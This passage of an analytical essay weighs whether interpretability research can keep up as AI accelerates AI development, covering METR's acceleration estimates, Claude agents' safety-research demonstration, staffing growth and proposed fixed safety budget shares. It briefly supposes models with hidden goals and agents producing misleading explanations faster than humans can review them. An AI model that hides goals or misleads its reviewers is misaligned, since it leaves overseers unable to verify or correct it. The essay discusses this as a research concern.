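The best outside evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI development at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of work with unusual access to the company's data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times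 the previous pace, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other labs' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning.

If the pace doubled, the work needed would grow as much in one year as it otherwise would in two. In the fourth-root example, it would grow by 41 percent a year instead of 19, and interpretability would no longer be gaining ground but would need productivity growth of 9 percent a year just to keep up. In the square-root case, the productivity growth needed would be 54 percent.

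Interpretability researchers can use AI too, but existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026). There are reasons to expect either outcome.

The case that interpretability benefits more rests on its relatively low use of compute. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple model in which researchers' labour and compute for experiments matter equally. If compute stays fixed, output grows with the square root of labour, so a tenfold increase in labour makes research about 3.2 times as productive. Cotra thinks it would take roughly a tenfold uplift to explain METR's findings. If interpretability depends more on labour, with an exponent of, say, 0.7 instead of 0.5, the same increase in labour would make it about 5 times as productive.

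Anthropic has some evidence that agents can do safety research cheaply. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine Claude agents worked on an AI safety problem for a total of 800 hours. They closed 97 percent of a performance gap using about $18,000 of compute, while two human researchers closed 23 percent of it in a week. If a researcher costs $500,000 to $2 million per year, the two researchers' week would have cost between about $19,000 and $77,000, so the agents closed about four times as much of the gap for no more money.

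That problem had a numerical score, however, so the agents could tell whether they were improving. Capabilities research has many such scores. Interpretability has a few, including the prediction tests that Tigges and colleagues used, but no score can establish that a model has no hidden goals. Agents could also produce misleading explanations faster than people can check them. According to The Decoder, human review of code has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Explanations of a model's internal workings are probably harder to review than code that can be tested.

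Labs also decide how to allocate the compute that AI agents run on. Suppose Anthropic had nine AI workers for every person on its interpretability and capabilities staff, and divided them in the same proportions as its compute. Interpretability would get about 0.5 percent of the AI workers, or 84, in addition to its 40 people. Its workforce would triple, but the staff ratio, counting AI workers, would fall from 2.2 percent to 0.7 percent. Automation would favour interpretability only if labs gave it a larger share of agents than it now has of compute, or if agents were much better at interpretability than at capabilities work.

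### Whether more people would help

New staff add research effort but need training. The central estimates for labs, startups and nonprofits rose from 20 interpretability staff in 2022 to 140 in 2025. Even if nobody left, at most one in seven of the 2025 staff had worked at these organisations for three years, so each of them had at least six less experienced colleagues. Supervising six people for half a day each per week would leave a senior researcher two working days for other work. If staff numbers had grown by 21 percent a year and nobody had left, more than half would have had three years' experience. The actual shortage of supervisors is probably less severe, because some newcomers had already done interpretability research at universities.

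New researchers may also contribute less than existing ones, because they duplicate others' work or take on less promising projects. In the fourth-root example, 30 percent more staff keeps pace with needed work only if doubling the staff raises output by at least 58 percent. If doubling raised it by only 41 percent, as the square-root rule gives, interpretability would fall behind even in the most favourable row of the table. But a small field may have so many neglected questions that new researchers still contribute almost as much as earlier ones did.

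The Human Genome Project's size suggests that interpretability has room to grow. In the comments on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese compared AI safety with that project, which he estimated had about 3,000 researchers at some 20 major centres between 1990 and 2003. He concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Interpretability had an estimated 265 full-time equivalents in 2025, including universities, or about an eleventh as many. At 30 percent growth a year, it would reach 3,000 in about nine years.

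The comparison is weak evidence about how many people interpretability needs. McAleese produced the figures with ChatGPT, and they range from about 400,000 people for the Apollo programme to one, Isaac Newton, for the law of gravity. The genome project also had a fixed target of about three billion letters, and researchers could count how many they had read. Interpretability researchers face new models every few months and have no agreed count of what remains to be understood.

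A commenter on the same post argued that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. That is a fair argument for expanding safety research in general, but a less clear one for expanding interpretability. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular relative to other alignment research, even though the field still needs people. Researchers who move into interpretability from other areas of safety don't increase the total effort on safety.

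### Fixed shares of research budgets

Some proposals would set a fixed ratio rather than estimate how much work is needed. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024). They wanted the money to address several research problems, including interpretability.

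A fixed share guarantees that safety spending grows as fast as the rest of the budget. If capabilities spending doubled every year, interpretability spending with a fixed share would double too. If the work needed grew with the square root of capabilities spending, interpretability spending would gain 41 percent a year on that work, instead of losing 8 percent.

The size of the proposed share is harder to justify, because the condition for catching up does not imply a third in particular. A third would also be a very large increase. Anthropic's R&D expense is about $19.4 billion a year, so safety would receive $6.5 billion, compared with about $1.2 billion now if its share of the whole budget matches its 6 percent share of compute. If interpretability kept its estimated 12 percent of safety spending, it would receive about $780 million. At the present cost of about $3.5 million per researcher,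 including compute, that would pay for more than 220 people at one company, compared with a central estimate of 140 across all labs, startups and nonprofits in 2025. Anthropic would have to phase the increase in over several years or spend most of it on compute and AI agents.

Reserving a fixed share of resources for safety could put a company at a disadvantage if its competitors didn't do the same, so voluntary pledges may not last. OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20 percent of the compute it had secured and reportedly delivered far less. A binding rule would treat competitors equally, but regulators would have to define safety spending, and companies would have an incentive to define it broadly. For example, training a model to make fewer false statements improves both safety and sales. A company could meet much of its quota by relabelling product work, including the use of interpretability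 in training, as safety work.

Auditors could probably catch a company that spent 6 percent of its compute on safety while claiming to spend a third. They would find it much harder to classify projects that serve both safety and capabilities. An overall safety quota also would not guarantee any compute for interpretability, because a company could spend all of it on monitoring or testing.
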